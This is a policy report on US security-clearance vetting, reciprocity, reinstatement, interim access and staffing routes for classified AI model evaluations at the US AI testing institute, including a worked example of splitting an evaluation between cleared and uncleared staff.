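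Foreign intelligence services also approach people who already have clearances. DiMolfetta (2026), in *China used websites to target security-clearance holders, officials say*, describes fake consulting companies that, according to prosecutors, persuaded US officials to sell sensitive government information. This kind of recruitment does not require the target to have relatives in China, so the case supports reporting rules like SEAD 3's more than denying people clearances because of their families.

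The best argument for the family rule is that even honest people can be coerced. The State Department warns that China arbitrarily bars some US citizens from leaving, so a cleared researcher who flies to China for a parent's funeral could come under pressure from Chinese officials. Interviews about the researcher's character can't rule that out. Parents living in China are also at some risk, and refusing the clearance arguably protects them.

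The process burdens researchers who have done nothing wrong, partly through delay. Hale's professor waited almost 35 months from application to approval, including two years before the government set out its concerns. Harvey's engineer waited more than 18 months and was then refused. An institute that needed either man to test a model due for release that year would have had to find someone else.

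Fear is better documented among academics than among people applying for clearances. Under the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme that began in 2018, prosecutors charged dozens of ethnic Chinese scientists and then dropped nearly all the charges, according to Sternstein. Yu Xie and colleagues later surveyed about 1,300 US-based academics of Chinese descent. Their results, published in 2023, showed that 72% did not feel safe as researchers and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had previously won federal grants, 45% said they now avoided applying. The respondents chose to take part, so the most worried may be overrepresented. Even so, people who avoid federal grants are unlikely to be eager to let federal investigators question their relatives.

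Some researchers with foreign ties have other job offers. Just Security points to Qiming, a Chinese programme that recruits researchers from abroad, and argues that treating every foreigner as a risk will push talent towards America's competitors. That argument concerns company laboratories and non-citizens, but a naturalised researcher who expects to be refused a clearance because of her parents could also decide to work elsewhere instead of for the government.

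More automated screening could add to the worry. Sternstein reports that the Pentagon plans to use software to check the academics it funds for ties to adversaries, after its inspector general found that two people were overseeing 27,000 research awards. David Cattler, a former head of DCSA, told her that such tools are useful for finding patterns but that human analysts have to judge context and intent. For example, software can easily find that two people wrote a paper together, but it is much less likely to show that one was the other's student ten years ago and that they haven't spoken since.

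The strict approach to family is easiest to defend for nuclear weapon design, where a leak could do harm for decades, and harder to defend for a Secret-level cyber test that becomes useless once a vendor fixes the flaw. SEAD 4 still applies the same standard to both. An agency that badly wanted Harvey's engineer for the cyber test would need an exception, perhaps one that limited what he saw and required a briefing before each trip to China.

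## Moving a clearance from one employer to another

Once an agency has cleared someone, other agencies generally have to accept its decision. This is called reciprocity, or "transfer of trust" in recent government reports. According to GAO, Congress included requirements on reciprocity and a single database of clearances in the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004. A move between agencies can still take months, because the new employer may have to make checks that reciprocity does not cover.

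### What agencies have to accept

The Security Executive Agent's *Reciprocity of Background Investigations and National Security Adjudications* (2018), usually called SEAD 7, sets the current rules. An agency that takes on a cleared person must search the government's databases for earlier investigations and decisions. If it finds a clearance at or above the level it needs, it has five business days to accept it. The agency may ask what has changed since the person's last questionnaire, but it normally can't demand a new one, review the old one or order new checks. The Department of Energy's *Checklist of Permitted Exceptions to Reciprocity* (2013) applies similar prohibitions to SCI, special access programs and Q clearances.

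An agency does not have to accept a clearance if:

- it is interim, limited or for one occasion only;
- the previous agency granted it as an exception under SEAD 4, for example with conditions attached;
- new information suggests that the person may no longer qualify;
- the last investigation is more than seven years old;
- an agency has suspended or revoked it;
- the new job involves SCI, a special access program or Restricted Data, and the Bond Amendment disqualifies the person;
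- the Director of National Intelligence has approved extra requirements for the new agency.

The exclusion for conditional clearances limits what an agency gains by making an exception for a scarce expert. If the Pentagon cleared an engineer with parents in China on condition that he be briefed before each visit to them, a second agency could do its own risk assessment and refuse him.

The seven-year limit matters less than it used to. Continuous vetting has replaced reinvestigation, so many people will soon have investigations more than seven years old. But DCSA's *FAQs* state that national policy still requires agencies to accept people whose reinvestigation the Pentagon deferred because they were in continuous vetting.

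The Director of National Intelligence settles disputes between agencies under SEAD 7, but the directive gives a researcher no right to enforce its rules or to appeal if a new agency ignores them.

### What a transfer leaves out

The new agency may have to decide again whether the person is suitable for the job. Officials often decide on reciprocity for suitability and for the clearance separately, using different standards.

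The new agency may also require a polygraph. If it does, it must accept an earlier test that is recent enough and of the right type. If the person has no such test, the agency makes a preliminary decision on the clearance, tests the person, and then makes a final decision.

Access to particular compartments does not transfer automatically either. Eligibility for SCI can carry over, but the person's need to know ended with the old job, and someone has to approve access for the new one.

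None of this extra work counts towards the five days. If an agency accepted a tester's clearance on day four, gave her a polygraph in the third month and ruled on the results in the fourth month, it could correctly report a transfer time of four days.

### The 24-month rule

People who leave cleared work usually have 24 months to return before they need a new investigation. The U.S. Army's *Security Clearances* describes this as a limit on the break in federal service, which includes work for contractors. SEAD 7 does not mention the 24-month limit, and *The 24-Month Clock*, a job-board article, notes that the reciprocity paragraph in the contractors' regulation gives no number of months.

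Sources disagree about whether someone who returns in time needs a new questionnaire. National Security Law Firm writes that the agency must review an updated one, whereas ClearanceJobs' *Can a security clearance be reinstated after it has been terminated?* says the person can return without one. The answer probably depends on whether the person is still enrolled in continuous vetting. DCSA's *Management of the Defense Information System for Security (DISS)* requires contractors to submit an updated form for a new employee who is eligible but no longer enrolled.

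Some rules are stricter. ClearanceJobs notes that special access can require a new questionnaire after a break of only 60 days. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *§ 25.29 Reinstatement of access authorization* allows reinstatement within 24 months only if the person has stayed with the same employer.

Staying with a cleared employer can also preserve eligibility for much longer than two years. If a contractor's employee stops needing classified access, the company can keep her record active for as long as it reasonably expects her to need access again. She stays in continuous vetting, reports foreign travel and takes annual training. DCSA does not treat this as a forbidden reserve of cleared staff, because the rule against such reserves applies to people who are not yet eligible.

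### A Defense Department analyst moves to CAISSI

Suppose an analyst with a Top Secret clearance and SCI access accepts a job at CAISSI. The move would go roughly as follows:

1. CAISSI asks the Commerce Department's security staff to take over her clearance.
2. They look for her record. Civilian agencies mainly use the Central Verification System, while the Pentagon uses the Defense Information System for Security (DISS). Intelligence agencies have a third database, Scattered Castles, which staff can open only in a secure facility.
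3. Commerce accepts the clearance within five business days. The Department of Commerce's *Investigative Reciprocity* describes much the same conditions as SEAD 7, including the usual seven-year limit.
4. Commerce decides whether it can also accept the Pentagon's suitability decision.
5. If she needs intelligence files for a test, the agency that holds them has to agree.

The fourth step could easily take the longest. OPM officials told GAO that agencies can accept an earlier suitability decision only if the core duties of the two jobs match, and the databases do not record those duties. Commerce may therefore have to request her old investigation file. The agency holding it has ten business days to send it.

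A reasonable estimate for the whole move is one to two months, since the clearance and the file should take about three weeks if everyone meets the deadlines. The move would take much longer if she had only a Secret clearance and the post required Top Secret, because Commerce would need additional investigation.

CAISSI could consult her before the transfer. SEAD 7 requires agencies to accept an active clearance for visits and exchanges of information, however old the investigation is. She could attend a classified meeting about test design while still working for the Pentagon. This provision does not cover secondments or task forces.

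### A laboratory physicist moves to an intelligence agency

A physicist with a Q clearance has had the same tier of investigation that a Top Secret clearance requires. An intelligence agency that hires her should be able to accept that investigation without ordering another. If the agency requires a polygraph and she has never taken one, the agency makes a preliminary decision on her clearance and schedules the test. It may also read her investigation file, which it normally could not do if the transfer did not require a polygraph.

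The agency then decides whether to hire her and which compartments she needs. Her access to particular weapons information ends when she leaves the laboratory, so she would need separate approval for a job that involves Restricted Data.

She should probably allow two to six months. That range is a guess, because nobody publishes times for this kind of move and the polygraph has no deadline. Intelligence agencies' data are also incomplete. An inspector general found in 2021 that the CIA had reported transfers for its contractors but not for its government employees.

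### A CAISSI evaluator returns after three years at an AI company

Suppose a cleared evaluator leaves CAISSI in October 2026 for a company that does no classified work, and wants to return in October 2029. Under the present rule, he could use his eligibility only until October 2028. To return, he would have to fill in a new questionnaire, listing any close foreign contacts he had made at the company, and go through a full investigation. At mid-2026 speeds, he would wait about five months for a Top Secret decision.

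Returning within two years would be much quicker. *Sitting in LOJ?*, a job-board guide, says that when someone returns to a contractor, DCSA generally handles the request to restore their eligibility within three business days.

The government plans to relax the rule. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Implementation Strategy* (2022) calls a return to cleared work "re-establishment of trust" and makes it one of five standard vetting scenarios. The table shows the current rule and the plan described in ClearanceJobs Blog's *New Vetting Scenarios Designed to Speed Up On-Boarding*.

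| Time away | Present rule | Planned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Under 24 months | Usually no new investigation | New questionnaire and fingerprints |
| 24 to 36 months | Full investigation | New questionnaire and fingerprints |
| 36 months to 5 years | Full investigation | New questionnaire and selected checks |
| Over 5 years | Full investigation | Probably a full investigation |

Under the planned rule, the evaluator could avoid the selected checks by returning a week before his third anniversary. According to the blog, the necessary software is expected in fiscal 2027, but the government has missed many deadlines for that system. In July, Kyzer (2026) confirmed in *Could Veterans Soon Have Five Years to Return to Cleared Work* that the two-year window still applied and reported that Congress had required a study of a five-year window, particularly for veterans.

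If he joined a company with classified contracts and it expected him to work on them, it could keep his eligibility active for all three years. His return would then be an ordinary transfer.

### How long transfers really take

The only recent official figure for transfer time is an average of about two days for April to June 2026, slightly longer than in the previous quarter. The Performance Accountability Council got it from DCSA. It covers only moves within the Department of War, as the Defense Department is now called, so it would exclude all three moves described above. Moves within the department should be the easiest, because DISS holds the records for both jobs. The council plans to extend the measure to other agencies once the new vetting software can collect the data.

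There is no reliable government-wide figure on reciprocity. ODNI requires agencies to report their reciprocity decisions every quarter, but GAO's *Federal Workforce* (2024) found that the data were too inconsistent and incomplete to use. ODNI first gave GAO fiscal 2019 data from 16 agencies, then found that it had data from 43. DCSA and the Defense Intelligence Agency had not reported how often they refused to accept a clearance, or why. DCSA told GAO in June 2023 that it had begun recording this by hand.

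GAO also surveyed 31 agencies about problems with transfers. Its headline counts include agencies that answered "rarely", so the table separately counts those that had a problem at least sometimes.

| Problem | At least rarely | At least sometimes |
|---|---|---|
| Databases lack necessary information | 28 of 31 | 19 of 31 |
| Other agencies reply late | 23 of 30 | 15 of 30 |
| Databases contain errors | 26 of 31 | 8 of 31 |
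| Other agencies decline to share information | 17 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
| Distrust of other agencies' vetting affects decisions | 17 of 31 | 5 of 31 |

Missing records and slow replies therefore seem to cause more trouble than distrust does, although agencies may be reluctant to tell an auditor that they distrust clearances they are required to accept. ODNI officials told GAO that some agencies reinvestigate people or reconsider their cases before accepting their clearances, contrary to SEAD 7. One agency objected that others grant SCI access without requiring a clean polygraph result. The sample was not representative, so these counts can't show how common each problem is across the government.

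Contractors were fairly positive about transfers. Of the 109 with recent experience of them, 66 were somewhat or extremely satisfied. Their main complaint was poor communication. Of the 48 who answered a question about delays, 40 said that agencies rarely or never told them what was happening. *Security Clearance Reciprocity*, by INSA, an association of intelligence contractors and officials, calls for enough adjudicators and polygraph staff to bring cleared people on board within 30 days, which suggests that agencies do not yet do this reliably.

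The shared records system that should fill in the missing information is still unfinished, more than twenty years after Congress asked for a single database. The Performance Accountability Council had set June 2026 as the date for a combined repository to handle transfers. In its latest report, the council instead expects DCSA to close the remaining gaps by September and to keep fixing unexpected problems until the end of the year. Even then, intelligence agencies may remain separate, since, according to ODNI, they did not plan to use the new vetting software. GAO reported that by May 2026 the government had not fully carried out any of the eight recommendations in the 2024 report.

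### Why this matters for AI safety

AI safety researchers often move between companies, non-profits and government, but the clearance system works best for people who stay in cleared jobs. A researcher who joins CAISSI for a two-year term and waits five to eight months for a Top Secret clearance has 16 to 19 months left for classified work. If she then spends three years at a non-profit and returns for another two-year term, she waits again. She could spend 10 to 16 of her 48 months in government unable to do the classified part of her job.

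A large AI company with classified contracts can keep a former evaluator's eligibility active, an option that a small non-profit without such contracts lacks. A researcher who hopes to return to government therefore has some reason to choose the company, even if the non-profit's work is closer to what she did at CAISI.

A time limit makes sense because, after someone leaves cleared work and continuous vetting ends, the government may not learn of new debts, an arrest or a consulting contract with a foreign company. A longer window would be safer if monitoring continued during the break. Kyzer argues that clearance holders should be better able to maintain their own eligibility outside traditional cleared jobs. AI researchers would then have to keep reporting foreign contacts and travel while doing unclassified work, and some agency would have to follow up on alerts from the monitoring. Proposals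 for a reserve corps of cleared experts are meant to solve the same problem by giving those experts a continuing link to government.

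## Ways to start work before a full clearance, or without one

An agency that cannot wait five to eight months for a Top Secret decision can still get some work done. It can start a new tester on unclassified tasks, grant temporary access to some secrets, borrow people who already have clearances, or clear outside experts before it needs them. It can also divide a test so that uncleared people do part of it. (A Limited Access Authorization can bring in a non-citizen for one project, but it excludes most of the secrets an AI tester would need.)

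### Starting on unclassified work

A preliminary determination lets someone begin a job while the investigation continues. To make one, an official reviews the questionnaire, the fingerprints and the few record checks most likely to turn up a serious problem. According to the Performance Accountability Council, this took an average of 24 days for high-risk posts and 11 for moderate-risk ones from April to June 2026. The council projected that the full process would take 146 and 82 days, respectively. A tester in a high-risk post could therefore start about four months earlier and use that time to write test software or run biology tests based on published science.

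She could not open a classified file in those four months, not even a Secret one, unless she also had an interim clearance. The Performance Accountability Council estimates that about 80% of workers do not have to wait for a final decision, but many of them will never handle classified information. The number of determinations jumped last spring partly because the Agriculture Department tripled its total for the lowest tier of posts.

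The figures are also unreliable, because the council has to ask each agency for them, only about half replied in the latest round, and agencies measure the time differently. The moderate-risk average was 12, 26 and then 8 days in three successive quarters. The high-risk average has been steadier, at 17 to 28 days over two years. The targets for the end of fiscal 2028 are 45 and 25 days, which is longer than the averages agencies report now. The targets may apply to nearly all cases rather than the average one, or the quicker agencies may be the ones that reply.

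An agency loses little by starting people before they are cleared, and the new employee takes most of the risk. She may leave a company job and move house, then learn in her sixth month that an adjudicator has denied her clearance. The agency still has a useful employee, but she can't do the job it hired her for. If this happens often, an institute ends up with plenty of staff and a backlog of classified tests that none of them are cleared to run.

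### Interim clearances and temporary access

An interim clearance gives access to classified information until the final decision. The applicant submits the full questionnaire, and the agency may grant the interim clearance if an initial review raises no concerns.

An interim clearance can save several months, according to experts consulted for *Building AI Surge Capacity* (O’Brien, Williams et al., 2025), a study of how the government could call up outside AI experts in a crisis. One said the Pentagon had recently moved towards issuing interim clearances within days or weeks. But some agencies use them much less than others, and some restrict holders so heavily that the clearance is of little use.

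The rules also limit what people with interim clearances can see. Under the federal regulation on industrial security, a contractor's employee with an interim Secret clearance cannot see Restricted Data. An interim Top Secret clearance gives access to Restricted Data only up to the Secret level, and access to SCI requires a separate decision by the agency that controls it. An interim clearance is therefore most useful for work such as a Secret-level cyber test, and would not let a contractor's tester see the most sensitive information on nuclear weapon design.

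Executive Order 12968 treats temporary eligibility as an exception. The agency has to justify it, limit it to identified categories of information and speed up the investigation. If the final decision goes against the applicant, access ends at once.

Interim clearances tend to go to people with simple histories. A researcher with parents in China or recent drug use is unlikely to get one, and is also likely to wait longest for the full decision.

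The obvious risk of an interim clearance is that the investigation turns up something after the person has already seen secrets. Rob Porter handled the president's papers as White House staff secretary for about a year on an interim clearance. Both of his former wives had told the FBI that he had abused them, which he denied. The FBI passed on what it had learned in 2017, but he kept his access until he resigned in February 2018, after the allegations became public. The initial check was part of the problem, but officials were also slow to act on what investigators found later. An AI institute cannot make people forget a secret question set, but it could limit the damage by showing those with interim clearances only part of it.

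A second kind of temporary access is for people who already have a clearance but need a higher one. Executive Order 12968 lets an agency give them specific information at the higher level for up to 180 days if the need is urgent and unlikely to recur. If the information belongs to another agency, that agency has to agree. A cyber specialist with a Secret clearance might use this access to read a Top Secret report on a single intrusion, but it would be hard to justify for someone who tests a new model every few months.

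### Borrowing people who already have clearances

An agency can ask another part of government to lend it a cleared employee, called a detailee. The borrowing agency normally has to accept the existing clearance, though checks that reciprocity doesn't cover can still take time. Finding the right person may be harder. Interviewees told the Institute for Law & AI and its partners that no comprehensive database of cleared AI security specialists exists, even inside government, and that agencies often don't know what skills other agencies' employees have.

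The easiest people to borrow from outside government probably work at federally funded research and development centres such as RAND and MITRE, which work mainly for the government and employ many cleared citizens. An agency can bring in outsiders by several routes. The times below exclude the wait for a new clearance.

| Route | Who can come | Time to arrange | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assignment under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act | Staff of universities, research centres and non-profits | 3–6 months, sometimes a year | Excludes for-profit companies; two years, extendable once by up to two more |
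| Expert or consultant appointment | Anyone | Potentially short, but internal reviews can slow it | Cannot do the work of regular staff |
| Schedule A appointment | Usually anyone | Weeks or months | The version for critical needs allows at most 60 days a year |
| Task order under an existing contract | The contractor's staff | Weeks, or up to two months | The agency needs a suitable contract already in place |

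The contract route is quick only if a suitable contract is already in place. Setting up a new one usually takes several months or more, and choosing a vendor under the ordinary procurement rules can take up to two years. The Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments can avoid many of those rules by using "other transaction" agreements, mostly for research and prototypes. The Commerce Department, which runs the US testing centre, lacks that authority.

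Some existing contracts let an agency redirect the work to meet mission needs. The contractors' staff already have clearances and accounts on government systems, so an agency that has checked in advance which contracts allow this could quickly move those staff to a new test.

Borrowed contractors cannot make decisions that belong to government. They can run a test and describe the results, but a federal official has to decide whether the model is too dangerous for some government use. The agency also needs staff who know enough to challenge the contractor's work. Without such staff, a report with the right clearance markings but based on a badly designed test could go straight to a minister or a general.

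The cleared people an agency can borrow may also lack the skills it needs. They may have spent years on radar or network defence and not know how to get the best performance out of a language model. Interviewees described people with world-class expertise in both AI and a second field as exceedingly rare. An institute that fills its posts with whoever is already cleared may still be unable to design the tests it needs.

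### Clearing outside experts in advance

An agency can build a reserve by choosing experts and clearing them before it needs them. The experts keep working for their usual employers until the agency calls them. The surge-capacity report gives the most detailed version of this idea.

Its researchers first asked AI security practitioners to suggest crises that might need federal help within two to five years. They turned these suggestions into seven scenarios, including stolen model weights and a hidden backdoor in an AI system that protects the power grid. They interviewed people in government, companies, universities and non-profits about where the relevant experts work. They then compared hiring routes by which experts each can reach, how long it takes, who pays, what work it allows and what conflicts of interest it creates.

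Interviewees said that a Secret clearance takes several months, and that Top Secret with SCI takes at least six months and often a year or more. Investigations have become faster since then. Interviewees also said that transferring a clearance between agencies can take weeks or months, and that contractors' clearances can be even harder to transfer. Many of these findings rest on one or a few unnamed experts, so they are good evidence that a problem exists but don't reliably show how common it is.

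The analysis covers only US citizens, which the researchers acknowledge leaves out a significant proportion of the AI security experts in the country. They leave the effect of the citizenship rule to future research. The exclusion makes sense for classified work, but it fits some of their scenarios less well. After a theft of model weights, for example, a Canadian specialist working for a contractor could assess the stolen model's capabilities without seeing classified information. The analysis therefore probably understates how much outside help is available for unclassified work in a crisis.

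O’Brien and colleagues make six recommendations:

- Agencies should list the AI security experts they already have, including who holds which clearance.
- The government should create a National AI Reserve Corps.
- Agencies should arrange contracts before a crisis, including "zero-hour" contracts that pay experts only for the hours they work.
- Congress should create a hiring authority that reaches company staff, or open the Intergovernmental Personnel Act to for-profit companies.
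- Agencies should create an expedited clearance track for AI security experts, with more use of interim clearances and more consistent treatment of past drug use.
- Agencies should hire and train recruiters who can judge technical candidates.

The expedited track would move AI experts to the front of the queue, so other applicants would wait longer unless the government also paid for more investigators, as the report recommends. The report also proposes that agencies run the suitability review and the clearance decision at the same time, which would not delay other applicants.

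The reserve corps is the most ambitious proposal, and the researchers think it is the only one that might be enough on its own. A small federal office would recruit members by skill, sponsor their clearances and train them together, perhaps twice a year. Members would become Special Government Employees, a status for people expected to work no more than 130 days a year, and could keep their company salaries while they served. Former officials warned that civilian reserves easily fall into confusion over who is in charge.

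It is unclear where the office should sit. The White House has prestige, but a new administration might drop the programme. The Department of Energy has the scientists, but emergency response is not its main mission. NIST understands the subject but has few resources. The Department of Homeland Security has the most relevant emergency powers, but several researchers at leading AI companies said that they, and probably their colleagues, would be less willing to work for it.

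Clearing a reserve would cost much less than hiring the same people full time. At the 2023 price of $5,410 for a Top Secret investigation, investigating 200 members would cost about $1.1 million. Employing them full time at the top of the ordinary federal pay scale, about $163,000 each in base pay, would cost nearly $33 million a year. The reserve would also have to pay for training, administration and members' wages while they serve.

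The legal basis for clearing reservists is less certain, because an agency has to show a foreseeable need for each clearance it requests. An appointed reservist with a defined role in a planned response probably meets that test, but someone on a list of promising people probably does not.

Conflicts of interest seem the most serious obstacle for model testing in particular. Special Government Employees face looser ethics rules than ordinary staff, but criminal law still bars them from official work that would directly and predictably affect their own finances. An engineer with shares in an AI company could hardly test that company's model, and testing a rival's might also be a problem. Agencies can sometimes waive the rule, but only case by case, possibly in the middle of an emergency. Reservists from universities and non-profits would have fewer conflicts, but less recent experience with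 the most advanced systems.

A reserve could appear ready for years before anyone found out that it didn't work. According to the report, a company may resist lending its experts during a crisis because it needs them itself. If the crisis began with the company's own model, the people who knew the most about it would be the least available, and they might also have the strongest conflicts of interest. Regular drills would reveal part of this problem, since members who cannot get away for a drill are unlikely to come in an emergency.

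### Dividing an evaluation

The last option is to arrange a test so that only a few people need clearances. Suppose the government wants to know whether a model can help with nuclear weapon design. The work might go like this:

1. Cleared specialists describe the form of the secret questions without giving their content: how long they are, how many steps they take and what kind of answer they need.
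2. Uncleared researchers write harmless questions of the same form, perhaps about jet engines. They build the software that puts each question to the model, lets it use tools such as a calculator, and grades the answer.
3. They run the software on the harmless questions and fix whatever goes wrong.
4. Cleared staff check the software for security problems, load it onto a classified network, add the secret questions and reference answers, and run the test.
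5. An official trained in classification reviews the results and releases a summary without secrets.

Most of the engineering happens in steps 2 and 3. A university or contractor could hire non-citizens to do it, and nobody has to wait for a background investigation. The weakness is that at step 5 the builders learn how well the model did but not why.

Invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose the secret test has 100 questions, and the summary tells the builders that the model got 30% right, compared with 80% on the harmless set. The cleared staff could have found the following in the full record:

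| What happened | Questions |
|---|---|
| Right, and the software marked it right | 30 |
| Right, but the software misread the units and marked it wrong | 15 |
| The model refused to answer | 25 |
| Wrong | 30 |

The model knew the answer to 45 of the 75 questions it tried, or 60%, twice the reported score. The 25 refusals show that its safeguards worked on the wording used in the test, but it may still have the knowledge, and someone who got round the safeguards might get those answers too. An engineer reading the transcripts would notice both problems within an hour, but the uncleared builders can't read them, and the weapons specialists may not realise that a refusal and a wrong answer mean different things.

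Mistakes of this kind mostly make a model look less capable than it is. Test builders normally improve a test by reading the model's failures and removing obstacles, such as a calculator error that makes the model give up. If they cannot see the failures, they cannot remove the obstacles, and a low score may falsely reassure the government. This problem is harder to notice than a refused clearance because nobody is alerted to it.

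The two teams can avoid some of the loss by agreeing beforehand on a list of error types, so that the summary gives separate counts for refusals, unreadable answers, tool failures and wrong answers. Those counts probably reveal little sensitive information, although a breakdown by topic might show which design problems are hard. The builders can also include harmless questions that sound dangerous, to measure how often the model refuses them. The best remedy is to have one or two cleared engineers who know the software well enough to repair it inside the secure room.

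Without such engineers, every repair needs another exchange between the teams. If the classification review and security check together take a week for each exchange, six rounds of repairs take six weeks, which is a problem if the developer plans to release the model in a month.

Dividing the work between uncleared and cleared staff works better in some fields than others. Uncleared staff can develop a cyber test using an old software flaw that the vendor has already fixed, because it closely resembles the secret flaw that will replace it. A question about jet engines is a much poorer substitute for one about weapon design, partly because the model is unlikely to refuse to answer it, as it might with the weapon question.

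### Rooms, networks and company clearances

Even staff with a final Top Secret clearance can handle SCI only in a room that meets the intelligence agencies' standards for walls, locks, alarms and soundproofing, and that an official has accredited. They must leave their phones outside, and the computers need separate authorisation. Building and approving the room and its computers can take longer than clearing the staff.

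Testing an AI model with secret questions takes more than a secure room for reading reports, because the model has to run on an accredited network. Typing a secret question into a company's ordinary chatbot would leak it. The developer can either give the government a copy of the model's weights or run the model in a data centre approved for secrets. A large model needs many specialised chips, and each new version has to be transferred too. Borrowing another agency's secure room is quicker than building one, but that agency's work comes first and the room may not have suitable computers.

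A company that does classified work also needs a facility clearance, which is a decision that the organisation itself can be trusted. A government agency or an already cleared contractor has to sponsor it for a specific need, and the company's senior managers need clearances too. If the staff will only use classified information at a government site, the company can get a facility clearance without its own secure room, which would suit a small non-profit that evaluates models.

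Foreign ownership complicates the decision, and many AI start-ups have raised money abroad. The company must declare any foreign investor with 5% or more of its shares and any significant foreign income or debt, among other things. For a minority stake, a formal board resolution that keeps the investor away from classified work may be enough. A foreign owner with real control may have to hand its voting rights to cleared US citizens. A less restrictive arrangement lets the owner keep representation on the board, but the company may need a special finding that its access to Top Secret information, SCI or Restricted Data serves the national interest.

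DCSA's 2026 strategic plan sets a target of completing the vetting for facility clearances and foreign ownership within 14 days in 90% of cases and within 30 days in the rest. Where a company has to limit a foreign owner's influence, the plan allows another 45 days on average. The 14 days start only when DCSA receives the company's paperwork, so a start-up that first has to find a sponsor and renegotiate with its investors would wait much longer.

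A reserve corps would not need a company clearance, because its members would serve as federal employees and their usual employers would never handle the classified information. It would still need accredited rooms, and if an agency called up 50 reservists in the same week but had only one such room with 12 desks, most of them would have nowhere to work.

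## Staffing classified evaluations at the US AI institute: a worked schedule

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an order that gave federal agencies 60 days to build a classified test of how well AI models can hack. An agency with no suitable cleared staff that day could not have recruited people and obtained their first clearances by the 1 August deadline. This mattered less because the order gave most of the work to agencies whose staff already have clearances.

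### What the order requires

The White House order puts the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in charge of the test. The NSA is the Pentagon's electronic spying and cyber agency, and CISA protects civilian government networks. The three must also set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model", and the NSA's director decides which models cross it.

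Developers can voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. An earlier draft of the executive order allowed 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). That might have given an agency time to find and borrow a cleared specialist after an unusual model arrived, but with 30 days it has to rely on people who are already cleared, have accounts on the right network and can start at once.

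It is unclear whether the agencies met the deadline. On 5 August, De Mooy (2026) wrote in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that the framework for developers was due that week and that officials seemed to have worked on it informally, without published criteria. By then the White House had discussed a framework with OpenAI and Anthropic but did not plan to release the details, according to Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*, whose columnist suspected that there was not yet much to hide. According to a press article reposted by the AI Now Institute, the other companies that would see the framework included Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia.

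Later that month the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said that his agency wanted access to "all the models". Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) notes that his remarks did not establish that the programme was fully operational, or that any company had submitted a model through it. A framework exists in some form, but the state of the classified test is not public. The White House also told developers that the programme would exclude open-weight models, which anyone can download. That reduces the number of models the testers have to handle.

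### What CAISSI does

The order gives CAISSI no direct role. The three lead agencies only have to consult the Commerce Secretary, through the director of NIST. CAISSI's remit, set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, is to "lead unclassified evaluations" of capabilities that could threaten national security, such as help with cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons. It also works with the intelligence agencies on test methods, which requires cleared staff.

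CAISSI's main asset is its access to companies. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to earlier ones with OpenAI and Anthropic. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that CAISSI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some on unreleased models, and that developers often supplied versions with weakened safeguards or none. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments. Their status became less clear when the White House told CAISSI to take down the announcement while officials finished the June order, according to a Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

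CAISSI can also draw on cleared people without hiring them. It chairs the TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) taskforce, which began in November 2024 with members from the Pentagon, the NSA, CISA, the National Institutes of Health, the Department of Energy and ten of its laboratories. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* puts membership at more than ten agencies by May 2026. The members run joint tests and share expertise and equipment, but they still work for their own agencies, so CAISSI depends on how much time those agencies will spare.

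### Who can apply for CAISSI's posts

CAISI's job notices either require citizenship but no clearance, or accept only people who already hold TS/SCI. Employers in cleared work usually choose someone first and then sponsor the clearance. The table includes a NIST post outside CAISI to show how a notice words that arrangement.

| Post | Clearance condition | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|
| AI research scientist, Applied Systems | None listed | Citizens |
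| Technical staff, Frontier Assessment | None listed | Citizens |
| Research security manager (NIST, not CAISSI) | Must be able to get and keep TS/SCI | Citizens who can pass the vetting |
| Cyber-offence specialist | Must already hold TS/SCI | Cleared citizens |
| Chemical-biological lead | Must already hold TS/SCI | Cleared citizens |

The posts without a clearance condition still require vetting. NIST's notice for an Applied Systems research scientist requires a drug test, a suitability check and a confidential financial disclosure. CAISI has an office in San Francisco, where a researcher could buy marijuana legally under state law and still lose the job by failing the drug test. The new employee may also have to serve a one-year trial period, after which NIST must end the appointment unless someone certifies in writing that keeping the employee is in the public interest. NIST's notice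 for a *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment* lists similar conditions for a job building test software and measuring what American and foreign models can do.

For the cyber-offence post, NIST explains that the duties "require immediate access to classified intelligence". The clearance is a "selective placement factor", which means that an applicant without one is rejected, however strong the rest of the application. The notice doesn't define a "current" clearance. Someone who left the NSA eighteen months ago could probably get their eligibility restored within days, but a strict personnel officer might still reject the application.

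The cyber notice's other requirements are more flexible than its clearance rule. Applicants need a suitable degree and a year's experience of offensive security work, such as finding flaws, writing exploits or reverse-engineering software, but they do not need experience with AI. NIST evidently decided that teaching a cleared hacker about language models would be easier than waiting for a machine-learning engineer to get a clearance.

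The chemical-biological post has no such flexibility. NIST's *Biologist, Lead for Large Language Model Chemical-Biological Security Evaluations*, which survives as a job-board copy dated 1 May 2026, requires a year's experience applying biology or a related field to security tests of AI systems. That field is only a few years old, and much of the work happens at companies and non-profits where nobody needs a clearance. An applicant must also hold TS/SCI, probably from a different job. These requirements would exclude both a biologist who had designed such tests at an AI company for three years without a clearance and a cleared Army biologist who had never tested a model.

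Hiring only people who are already cleared saves CAISSI months of waiting. But it doesn't increase the government's supply of cleared AI specialists, because each hire is likely to come from another agency or from a contractor working for one.

### The schedule

Suppose an agency had started to staff the classified cyber test on the day of the order. According to NIST's *Apply on USAJobs*, CAISI kept a notice for an AI research scientist open from 4 to 29 December 2025, or 25 days. Its notices use direct-hire authority, which lets NIST hire without ranking applicants or giving veterans the usual preference. If reading applications, holding interviews and making an offer takes another 20 days, recruitment takes 45 days in all.

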